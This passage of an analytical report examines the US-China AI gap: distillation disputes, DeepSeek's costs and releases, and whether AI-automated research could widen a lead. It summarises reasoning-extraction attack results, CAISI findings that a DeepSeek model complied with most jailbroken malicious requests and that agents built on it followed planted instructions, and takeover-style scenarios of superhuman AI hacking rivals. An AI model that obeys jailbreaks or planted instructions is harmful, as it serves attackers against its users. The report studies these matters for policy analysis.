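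All these figures are very uncertain. Scher's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the fall is between twofold and 200-fold. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, that range means a wait of five to 40 months. Epoch AI's range, twofold to 50-fold, is not much narrower.

Scher's kind of estimate is more relevant to judging a window of vulnerability, because a government wants to know when an actual rival will catch up by whatever means. But a catch-up rate that includes distillation holds only while the rival can access the leader's models.

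The measured lag is consistent with very different rates of decline in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Chinese developers trail the leaders by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index. That lag implies a 52-fold yearly fall if they used a tenth of the leaders' compute for each model, but less than a sevenfold fall if they used a third. China's share of the world's chips can't show which fraction is right, because companies rarely disclose how much compute goes into a single model.

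### The 2026 dispute over distillation

Since early 2025, American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

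On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies listed the models each company had targeted and alleged that Moonshot alone had used 18, including Claude Fable 5.

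The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that, according to the advisory, developers spread their requests across many accounts and bought access through a grey market of resellers known as transfer stations. When one route closed, their systems automatically switched to another. The developers also asked models to write out the reasoning behind answers they had already given, because that reasoning is valuable training material and American companies usually hide it. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them.

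A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. Beijing said that many AI companies use distillation, and its Commerce Ministry had claimed in July that American companies distil Chinese models. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that month that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. The American agencies accept that distillation is common and often legitimate, but object to covert collection on an industrial scale. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute called the claims "still contested allegations" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

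Chinese developers almost certainly used American models, since some of their own papers describe it. How much they gained is much less clear. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. We can't tell who is right from the number of exchanges, because a million questions may yield a valuable new skill or answers that the developer throws away.

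American companies have since made distillation harder. On 12 October Anthropic said early evidence showed that unauthorised distillers could extract 90 to 99 per cent less data from Claude. On 20 November OpenAI published the results of internal attacks on its models. Attempts to extract hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protection and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026), which reports these figures, notes that they come from the companies' own tests and estimates.

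In the same article, a researcher at a large Chinese technology company said that useful data that once took one attempt to get may now take 10. That matches the lower end of Anthropic's range, which is somewhat reassuring because the two sources have opposite interests. Another person in the Chinese data industry thought the defences might hurt more than the limits on chips do.

Even a 99 per cent cut to 200 million exchanges would leave two million, which may still be enough for useful distillation. DeepSeek's work suggested in January 2025 that fewer than a million samples from a stronger model could greatly improve a smaller one, according to Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*. The comparison is rough, because a frontier model probably needs more and better data than a small one. A defence that only some American companies adopt will mostly shift distillation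 to other companies' models. Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's become harder to use, a person familiar with the company told reporters in The Business Times.

The same person said that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's development. The evidence about DeepSeek is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* mentions a report in The Information that DeepSeek is now struggling to cope with models' hidden reasoning, but cites no delayed model or lower score that would show the effect.

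### What the defences could reveal

The crackdown is a natural experiment in how much Chinese developers relied on American models. If they built their recent models mainly through their own research, losing access to American ones should make little difference. If the lag grows after the defences take hold, part of their earlier catching up depended on that access.

The size of the change would also be informative. For example, a follower might have a tenth of the leader's compute and lag by seven months. If losing its teachers slowed the yearly fall in the compute it needs from 52-fold to 16-fold, its lag would grow to 10 months. If the yearly fall slowed to sixfold, the lag would grow to 15 months. An increase of a few weeks would suggest that the borrowing had mattered little or had continued.

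Other changes make the experiment somewhat harder to interpret. The American rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November, five weeks after Anthropic announced its results and a day before OpenAI did. A delay in a Chinese model could therefore be due to the rule or to a change in distillation. DeepSeek may offer the best comparison, because it is moving to Huawei chips and should depend less on rented Nvidia ones. If its lag grew as much as Moonshot's, the change in distillation would be the more likely cause, unless the move to Huawei caused the delay.

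Comparing how far a rival falls behind in different skills would help to separate the causes. A shortage of compute should hold back a new model in most skills. Losing access to hidden reasoning should hurt most in mathematics, coding and long tasks done without supervision, where a model learns more from the steps of a solution than from the final answer. Evaluators would also have to check companies that never distilled American models, because if these fell behind at the same rate, the leaders had simply sped up.

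An unchanged lag would be harder to interpret, because Chinese developers might never have needed the American models, or might still have access to them through resellers. Grey-market prices would help to distinguish these explanations. If access to Claude's answers remained cheap and plentiful, developers had not really been cut off, and the unchanged lag would not show whether they needed the models.

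The first results may also exaggerate how much was borrowed. A team that has spent two years building its training around another company's answers will be slower after losing them than if it had never relied on them. The Shanghai researchers warned in 2024 that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work. The companies would recover some of the lost ground as they rebuilt their own research and bought more data from human experts. A lag that jumped in the first half of 2027 and then shrank would point to a temporary dependence. If the lag stayed longer than before through several flagship releases, that would be much better evidence that American models had contributed to the companies' progress.

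## What did DeepSeek's 2025 releases show?

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a Chinese developer catching up, because it publishes its models' parameters and explains how it trained them. The company is an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reported that V3 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard tests, after a training run costing only $5.6 million.

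V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces computation. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. It used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 sold in China under the first American export controls, which has slower connections between chips. To compensate, DeepSeek arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them.

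On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by training V3's base model to reason at length before answering. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers describe an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned almost entirely by trial and error. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program gave each answer a reward, mainly for being correct. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its score:

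(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each answer's points and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. R1-Zero's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

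But if all 16 answers are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published days after R1's release, Dario Amodei called V3 the real innovation for a similar reason. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek.

Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent after R1 appeared. Investors were probably reacting to the publicity more than to new information, since DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier. The fall was also poor evidence about the American lead, because investors may have expected AI companies to need fewer chips, which could have been true whichever country was ahead. If so, they were wrong, because Nvidia is likely to ship more computing power in 2026 than the world had installed before.

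### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the hours its chips had worked by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It later did the same for R1:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
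| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: reinforcement learning | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The V3 report states that its cost figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on the output of a model from the R1 series, so it must have had an early version of R1 before it finished V3. The report lists no cost for training that model.

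Trial runs can use far more computing than the final one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on an open American model of the same name, describes how the model's developers chose the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, for one stage of post-training. They tried four values, running each on 256 chips for 36 hours. This took about 37,000 chip-hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek listed for all of V3's post-training.

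DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, though nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Amodei estimated that the chips had cost about $1 billion, and that the largest American AI companies had perhaps two or three times as many. In 56 hours, 50,000 chips provide as many chip-hours as V3's entire listed training used. Comparing V3's $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend therefore compares the cost of one training run with a whole company's budget.

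*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated a claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. Comparing V3 with a single model gives a smaller ratio. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was no better than V3, took 30.84 million chip-hours to train. That is 11 times V3's total, and Meta used H100s, which are faster than the chips DeepSeek used.

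DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million hours for a model of V3's design, close to the reported 2.8 million. Outsiders can check V3's size from its published parameters, but as Amodei pointed out, they can't check how much text DeepSeek trained it on.

DeepSeek gave no cost or hardware figures for R1 in January 2025, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*. The figures appeared that September in a peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*. DeepSeek had trained R1 on 512 H800 chips for $294,000, after trials with a smaller model on older A100 chips. This was in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, though some readers took the $294,000 as the full price of a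 frontier model.

The *Nature* version also describes how DeepSeek tried to keep test questions out of its training data. In mathematics alone, the company removed about six million texts that shared a run of words with a test question or answer. It admitted that this method misses paraphrased questions, so R1's scores on tests published before 2024 may be too high. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", allowing others to verify and improve its methods. But peer reviewers don't audit a company's computing bills, so the cost is still DeepSeek's own figure.

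### Three ways to read the episode

If the American lead was an illusion, DeepSeek should have matched the next American models as quickly as it had matched o1. The best argument that it was an illusion is that DeepSeek got close to the frontier with restricted chips and a fairly simple method. American companies seemed to have no secret that a talented rival could not work out, and their extra chips seemed to help them little. Other Chinese companies also kept pace, and The Wire China's *Scoring the AI Race, a Year after the DeepSeek Shock* describes them as producing one competitive model after another.

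Amodei argued instead that DeepSeek had followed the expected fall in costs. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given standard was falling about fourfold a year. On that trend, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost three to four times less than Sonnet by the end of 2024. He thought V3 was enough weaker than Sonnet to halve the expected cost again, so it should have cost six to eight times less. Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. V3 cost 5.4 times less than Sonnet if Sonnet cost $30 million, and nine times less if it cost $50 million, both of which are close to his trend.

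The comparison with Llama supports Amodei's argument less well. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B only five months before V3, and at a fourfold yearly rate costs should have fallen by a factor of about 1.8 in that time, not 11. But Llama uses all its parameters for every token, so it is expensive for its quality. Amodei also had an interest in the outcome, since he was defending export controls that hold back his company's Chinese rivals. His reading can still be tested, because it implies that American companies would soon make similar savings and spend them on better models, leaving DeepSeek about as far behind as before.

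On a third reading, DeepSeek was close to the frontier but too short of compute to stay there. Its chief executive had said that the company's problem was never money but bans on advanced chips. In October 2023 the United States banned sales to China of the H800, the chip DeepSeek used for V3, so the company could not legally buy more. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was also new in January 2025, and raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Amodei warned that several companies could compete at that level of spending, but not once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions. If compute was the limit, DeepSeek's major releases should have become less frequent, its lag behind the frontier should have grown, and it should have done worst on abilities that need the most training.

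### What CAISI found in September 2025

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests, some of them private. The DeepSeek models were R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every test. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber operations, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. V3.1 came out in August 2025, the same month as GPT-5, its strongest competitor.

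These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the lead was an illusion, and the cost results support Amodei. Within eight months of R1's release, an American company was offering a model that performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 per cent less on average to use. However, this figure compares the prices users paid, and a company can set its prices below its costs.

CAISI also found serious security weaknesses. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Such flaws might discourage companies from using DeepSeek's models, but they don't show that the models are less capable. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek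 models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the results showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That was true of some tests, but the evaluation covered only one moment, so it could not show whether the gap was growing.

### DeepSeek's own account of its compute

Three months later, DeepSeek's researchers wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that the gap between open and closed models "appears to be widening". They blamed inefficient designs, open models' weakness at tasks that require tools, and too little computing power spent on post-training. They also said V3.2 had narrower knowledge of the world because it had less training overall. The test results fit this explanation, although a company that wants more chips has a reason to blame a shortage of them. V3.2 nearly matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro on a mathematics competition, scoring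 93 per cent to Gemini's 95, but trailed it by 25 per cent to 38 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects.

V3.2-Speciale, a special version, did better by reasoning for longer. It equalled Gemini's rating on competitive programming problems, but used about 77,000 tokens per problem to Gemini's 22,000. Generating the extra tokens takes more computing power, which is a drawback for a country short of chips.

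Amodei's warning that cheap reasoning gains would run out also looks right. Post-training took 0.2 per cent as many chip-hours as pre-training for V3, about 5.5 per cent for R1 and over 10 per cent for V3.2. DeepSeek wrote that V3.2's performance kept improving as post-training compute increased.

### V4 and the move to Huawei

DeepSeek released a preview of its next flagship, V4, in April 2026, 16 months after V3. V3 had followed V2 by only about seven months. A shortage of compute could explain the longer wait, but so could the time needed to develop V4's substantially new design.

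A rough calculation also suggests that DeepSeek's largest training runs were growing no faster than the world's stock of AI compute. Pre-training compute is approximately proportional to the number of parameters used per token multiplied by the number of tokens. V3 used 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. V4 Pro used 49 billion and 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so its pre-training took about three times as much compute. At 2.6-fold a year, the world's stock of AI compute would have grown 3.6-fold in the 16 months between the two releases. The estimate leaves out post-training.

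V4's lag doesn't show a clear decline, however:

| Model | Released | Estimated lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 7 to 10 months | Amodei's judgement |
| R1 | January 2025 | 1 to 4 months | time since the full and preview versions of o1 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 7.5 months | Epoch AI's index |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI's tests |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek's own estimate, for reasoning |

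R1 is the exception, because DeepSeek copied a new kind of model when the first examples were still cheap to match. OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 came out, and DeepSeek did not match o3 until V3.2. Excluding R1, the independent estimates are all between seven and ten months. They come from different methods, so a change of a month or two could easily go unnoticed.

V4 also regained some of DeepSeek's cost advantage. CAISI found it cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. DeepSeek could therefore offer an older level of ability at a low price while remaining well behind the best American models, which is roughly what we would expect if Amodei's reading is right.

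DeepSeek tested a method for overlapping calculation with communication on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and reported that it ran general workloads 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as a strong alternative. This is limited evidence of a move away from Nvidia. The workloads involved using a trained model, which is much easier than pre-training a new one, and the code DeepSeek published for the method was written for Nvidia's software. If DeepSeek pre-trained its next flagship on Huawei chips and the lag stayed at about eight months, that would be strong evidence against the compute-shortage reading.

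DeepSeek's difficulties also did not hold back China as a whole. Moonshot took first place among Chinese developers in CAISI's tests in November 2025. DeepSeek regained it with V4 the following April, but Z.ai and Moonshot released stronger models that summer. An analyst who followed only DeepSeek would have mistaken one company's long development cycle for a national slowdown.

### The second shock: Kimi K3

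Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index between July and mid-September 2026. At first, only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above it, according to ABC News. Six more models then passed it, roughly one every 10 days.

Rankings exaggerate such changes because they count models and ignore the size of the gaps between them. If an American company releases three versions of a model that each score one point more than Kimi K3, K3 drops three places, though the American lead is only a point. Third place in July might likewise have meant being nearly level with the top two or far behind them. Artificial Analysis also changed its tests between August and November, which may explain part of the fall.

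R1 alarmed people because it seemed so cheap, and Kimi K3 because it ranked so high. In both cases, the strongest claims about the American lead came within days of the release, before anyone could see how long the follower would stay close. In their joint test of Kimi K3 that same month, British and American testers found it far behind the best American models at attacking browser software, which the ranking could not have revealed.

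### How much one release should change an analyst's mind

Suppose an analyst at the start of 2025 considers the three readings of DeepSeek equally likely. The analyst thinks the chance of DeepSeek matching o1 within a few months is 90 per cent if the American lead is an illusion, 60 per cent if DeepSeek is following the cost trend, and 50 per cent if it is short of compute. After R1, the probabilities of the three readings become 45, 30 and 25 per cent respectively. The analyst should give the illusion reading more weight than before but still think it more likely wrong than right.

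DeepSeek then fails to catch the leaders again for more than a year. If the analyst gives that outcome a probability of 10 per cent under the illusion reading, 60 per cent under the cost-trend reading and 70 per cent under the compute-shortage reading, the probabilities of the three readings become 11, 45 and 44 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a later failure to catch up can outweigh a spectacular launch, because all three readings allowed for a model like R1 but the illusion reading made the later failure unlikely.

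The evidence up to V4 can't separate those two explanations, because the steady lag favours the cost trend while the longer wait between flagships favours a shortage of compute. DeepSeek's next flagship, which will appear in August 2027 if it takes another 16 months, should help. A release by then with a lag of about eight months would support Amodei's reading, while a later release that was a year or more behind would suggest that the chip shortage had begun to slow DeepSeek down.

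## Could a small lead widen once AI does AI research?

Since 2023 the Chinese lag has gone up and down without a clear trend, but people did most of the AI research in those years. If AI systems take over that work, the developer with the best model will also have the best researchers, and its lead might start to grow.

### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*. In the argument, copies of an AI system that can do an AI researcher's work build a model that is even better at research, and this repeats until, within months, the leader has moved from roughly human-level systems to substantially superhuman ones. A rival only a few months behind still has roughly human-level systems. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superhuman systems might be decisive even before their owner deployed them widely, for example by hacking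 a rival's armed forces.

He says a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, but he calls it only "plausible" that months would be enough, and only if the intelligence explosion is rapid. He also wants a long lead for safety, because the leader might need to stop for six months partway through to make sure it could control its systems. It could do that with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one.

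The weakest part of the case, as Aschenbrenner himself points out, is that a small lead widens only if the leading country can keep its secrets. He expected American algorithms to be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, but he also expected China to steal them unless security improved. He thought China might even steal the automated researcher, start its own intelligence explosion and finish first by taking fewer precautions.

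*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters hold that once AI does the research, any gap can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. One of its examples is a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Chinese models released in 2026 have trailed the leading models by four to eight months, much as earlier ones did, but those later cycles have barely begun.

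### What a fixed lag does to the gap

Amadori and colleagues describe the expected progress as exponentially compounding, but exponential growth would not by itself widen a lead in relative terms. Suppose the leader's capability at time *t* is *C*₀e^(*gt*), and the follower moves along the same curve *L* months later. The leader's capability divided by the follower's is

e^(*gt*) / e^(*g*(*t* − *L*)) = e^(*gL*),

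which doesn't depend on *t*. If capability doubles every year, a leader with a six-month lead is always 1.41 times as capable as the follower.

A hyperbolic curve behaves differently. Suppose capability is *k*/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The follower's capability is *k*/(*T* − *t* + *L*), so the ratio is

1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*),

and it grows as *T* approaches. With a six-month lag, and the leader's capability set at 1 when 24 months remain:

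| Months before *T* | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 1 | 24.0 | 3.4 | 7 |

The follower makes no mistakes here and is never more than six months behind. Its relative position gets worse only because each six months brings more progress than the last.

The growth curve depends on how much improvements in AI speed up further research. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth is exponential if the rate of improvement is proportional to capability, and hyperbolic if it is proportional to the square of capability, so that doubling capability makes improvement four times as fast.

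The size of the ratio also depends on what we measure. Ord gives the example of a system's average time between failures, which could rise towards infinity while its share of correct answers only approached 100 per cent. A leader that worked seven times as long between failures might be right 99 per cent of the time and the follower 93 per cent. The gap would be much wider on a task with 50 steps that must all go right, where the leader would succeed about 61 per cent of the time and the follower 3 per cent.

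### Why the curve would stop before *T*

Nobody expects capability to become infinite. Ord argues that a hyperbola could fit part of the process well and then stop fitting.

The generation time is how long it takes to build a better AI system and put it to work on the next one. Ord proves that if this time has a minimum, capability cannot reach infinity by any fixed date, however much each generation adds, because only a limited number of generations fit before that date. He illustrates the point with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, in which each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers. The doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on with no minimum, so computing speed reaches infinity after four years.

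Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months. At the start, a six-month lead is a quarter of a doubling and makes the leader 1.19 times as capable. Once doublings take three months, the same lead equals two doublings and makes the leader 4 times as capable, and the ratio stays at that level. A lead could therefore widen considerably without a mathematical explosion. Three months is a realistic minimum at present, since frontier training runs can take that long or longer, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Developers can partly get round this by improving a model repeatedly after its main training.

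The other reason is that capability might level off at the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow, perhaps far below any limit on intelligence itself. Suppose both countries in the table hit such a ceiling at 24. The follower gets there six months after the leader, and the ratio falls from 7 back to 1. The leader would be more than twice as capable for 10 months in all. If the ceiling were at 4, the ratio would never exceed 2.

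If there is a ceiling, the lead is temporary, though it may be very large while it lasts. The leader would have to use it within months, and a rival that expected a low ceiling would have good reason to wait.

### Would a rival follow the same curve?

A follower with fewer chips might fall further behind in months as well. In a standard model that Ord discusses, the speed of automated research is proportional to compute raised to a power λ, which is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute improves 32 per cent as fast as the leader did from the same starting level. Progress that took the leader 12 months would take the follower 38.

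The need for compute is also a strong objection to the idea of an explosion, because automated researchers would still have to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was used for experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues consider this unsettled, because developers can already predict some large-scale results from small trials.

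A shortage of compute would slow the leader, but it would not help a country with even fewer chips. If chips limited the speed of automated research, the American advantage in chips would matter more than it does now, and the lead would grow roughly as fast as chips allowed.

Theft is a better objection to a lasting lead. A rival that stole the leader's model one month before *T* would immediately bring the ratio in the table down from 7 to 1. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any such advantage short-lived. But a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute could run only a tenth as many copies of the model, so it would start to fall behind again unless it kept stealing.

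### What the companies report

Almost all the evidence about AI-run research comes from the companies that do it. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Chan and colleagues repeat the figure, but their paper is not an independent check, since its authors include Anthropic's Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

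Even if the 26 per cent figure is right, it does not imply a large speedup. Suppose AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before. If the tasks had to be done in sequence, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the remaining tasks, so the true gain may be larger, but slow human steps still limit it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

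In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, but the company did not claim that this had doubled its pace of progress. It estimated that doubling the pace through staff productivity would take a gain roughly 10 times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work would be enough. If so, a real fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace. It is more likely that the staff overestimated their gain. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put their own gains at between 1.4-fold and twofold.

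OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September 2026, when it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also counts 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day worked by a person, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

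Benchmark scores are a better guide, because outsiders can check some of them. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* argues that an upward curve in benchmark results is the clearest sign of acceleration, and that researchers' productivity has probably not risen enough to cause a large one. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did score well above the earlier trend on the company's own version of the Epoch index. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about the jump, suggests that Anthropic may simply have trained a larger model, in which case progress would slow again once growth in compute returned to normal.

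### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and chips stops growing. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
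- the increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's index;
- the response of the index to better algorithms.

Acceleration sustains itself if the return to research, multiplied by the response of the index to algorithmic efficiency and by the proportional increase in research effort from one extra index point, is greater than 1. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, as assumed here, the return to research is 1. Data on past models suggest that the response of the index is about 6.5. One extra point on the index must then raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

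To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that period, each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Research also depends on chips, so a gain in engineers' productivity overstates the gain in research.

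Their conclusion that feedback is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but it depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research would be ln 6 / ln 3, or 1.6, and the threshold would fall to about 9 per cent. At a tenfold rate, another estimate they cite, it would fall to about 7 per cent, below the reported gain. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

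The feedback would be stronger after full automation, because more efficient AI would then directly increase the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that put the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If it stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, progress would become 10 times as fast within about a year and a half. Once both countries had reached that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's speed. This is the best quantitative support for Aschenbrenner's argument, but it assumes complete automation and no delays from experiments or data.

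### What pauses and withheld models do to a lead

American developers paused some of their training and held back some models in 2026. If the follower carries on, a pause shortens the lead by the length of the pause. With a six-month lead, a two-week pause would only reduce the ratio one month before *T* from 7 to 6.5, while a three-month pause would reduce it to 4. The six-month delay that Aschenbrenner considered would eliminate the lead.

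These figures are for a country with only one leading developer. The American lead is that of the most advanced American company, so a pause at OpenAI would reduce it little if Anthropic were almost level and kept working. This fits Anthropic's view, reported by The Next Web, that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. Anthropic wants a pause that several laboratories in several countries could verify. If all developers stopped for the same period, their leads would stay the same.

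Pressure for a longer slowdown is coming from inside the companies. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If American companies alone took his advice, China's lag would shrink, and an analyst might mistake this for a Chinese breakthrough.

Unlike pausing, withholding a model from release lets its developer keep using it for research. The developer's lead shrinks if judged by public models, but its actual lead continues, and rivals can't distil the withheld model because they have no access to it. Later, though, the developer has less revenue to spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even minor delays in putting models on sale could slow further growth in compute. Withholding a model may therefore lengthen a lead for some months and then shorten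 it.

### What a widening lead would look like

A sustained acceleration by the leader that its followers do not match would support Aschenbrenner's argument. If the United States and China both doubled their pace on Epoch's index, a six-month lag would equal 14 points instead of seven. If the American rate doubled to 28 points a year while China's stayed at 14, the gap after a year would be 21 points, but the lag would have grown only to nine months. Those three extra months are within the normal variation between one Chinese release and another, so the gap in points would be the better warning.

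One year of such figures would not show that an explosion had begun. Ord points out that no measurement over a limited period can settle that, because the outcome depends on what happens to the loop later. Evidence from inside the companies could help, but *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says this evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

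An analyst would also have to rule out other causes. If the gap grew because Chinese progress had slowed, the more likely explanations would be lost access to chips or to American models. If American progress had sped up, the companies might just have used more compute, as Anthropic may have done for Mythos Preview. Under the feedback argument, the leader would get more capability from the same compute, and this advantage would grow with each generation of models. If that continued for several generations while Chinese developers kept their old pace, it would be hard to explain without AI-run research.

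## Would a lead in AI bring military dominance?

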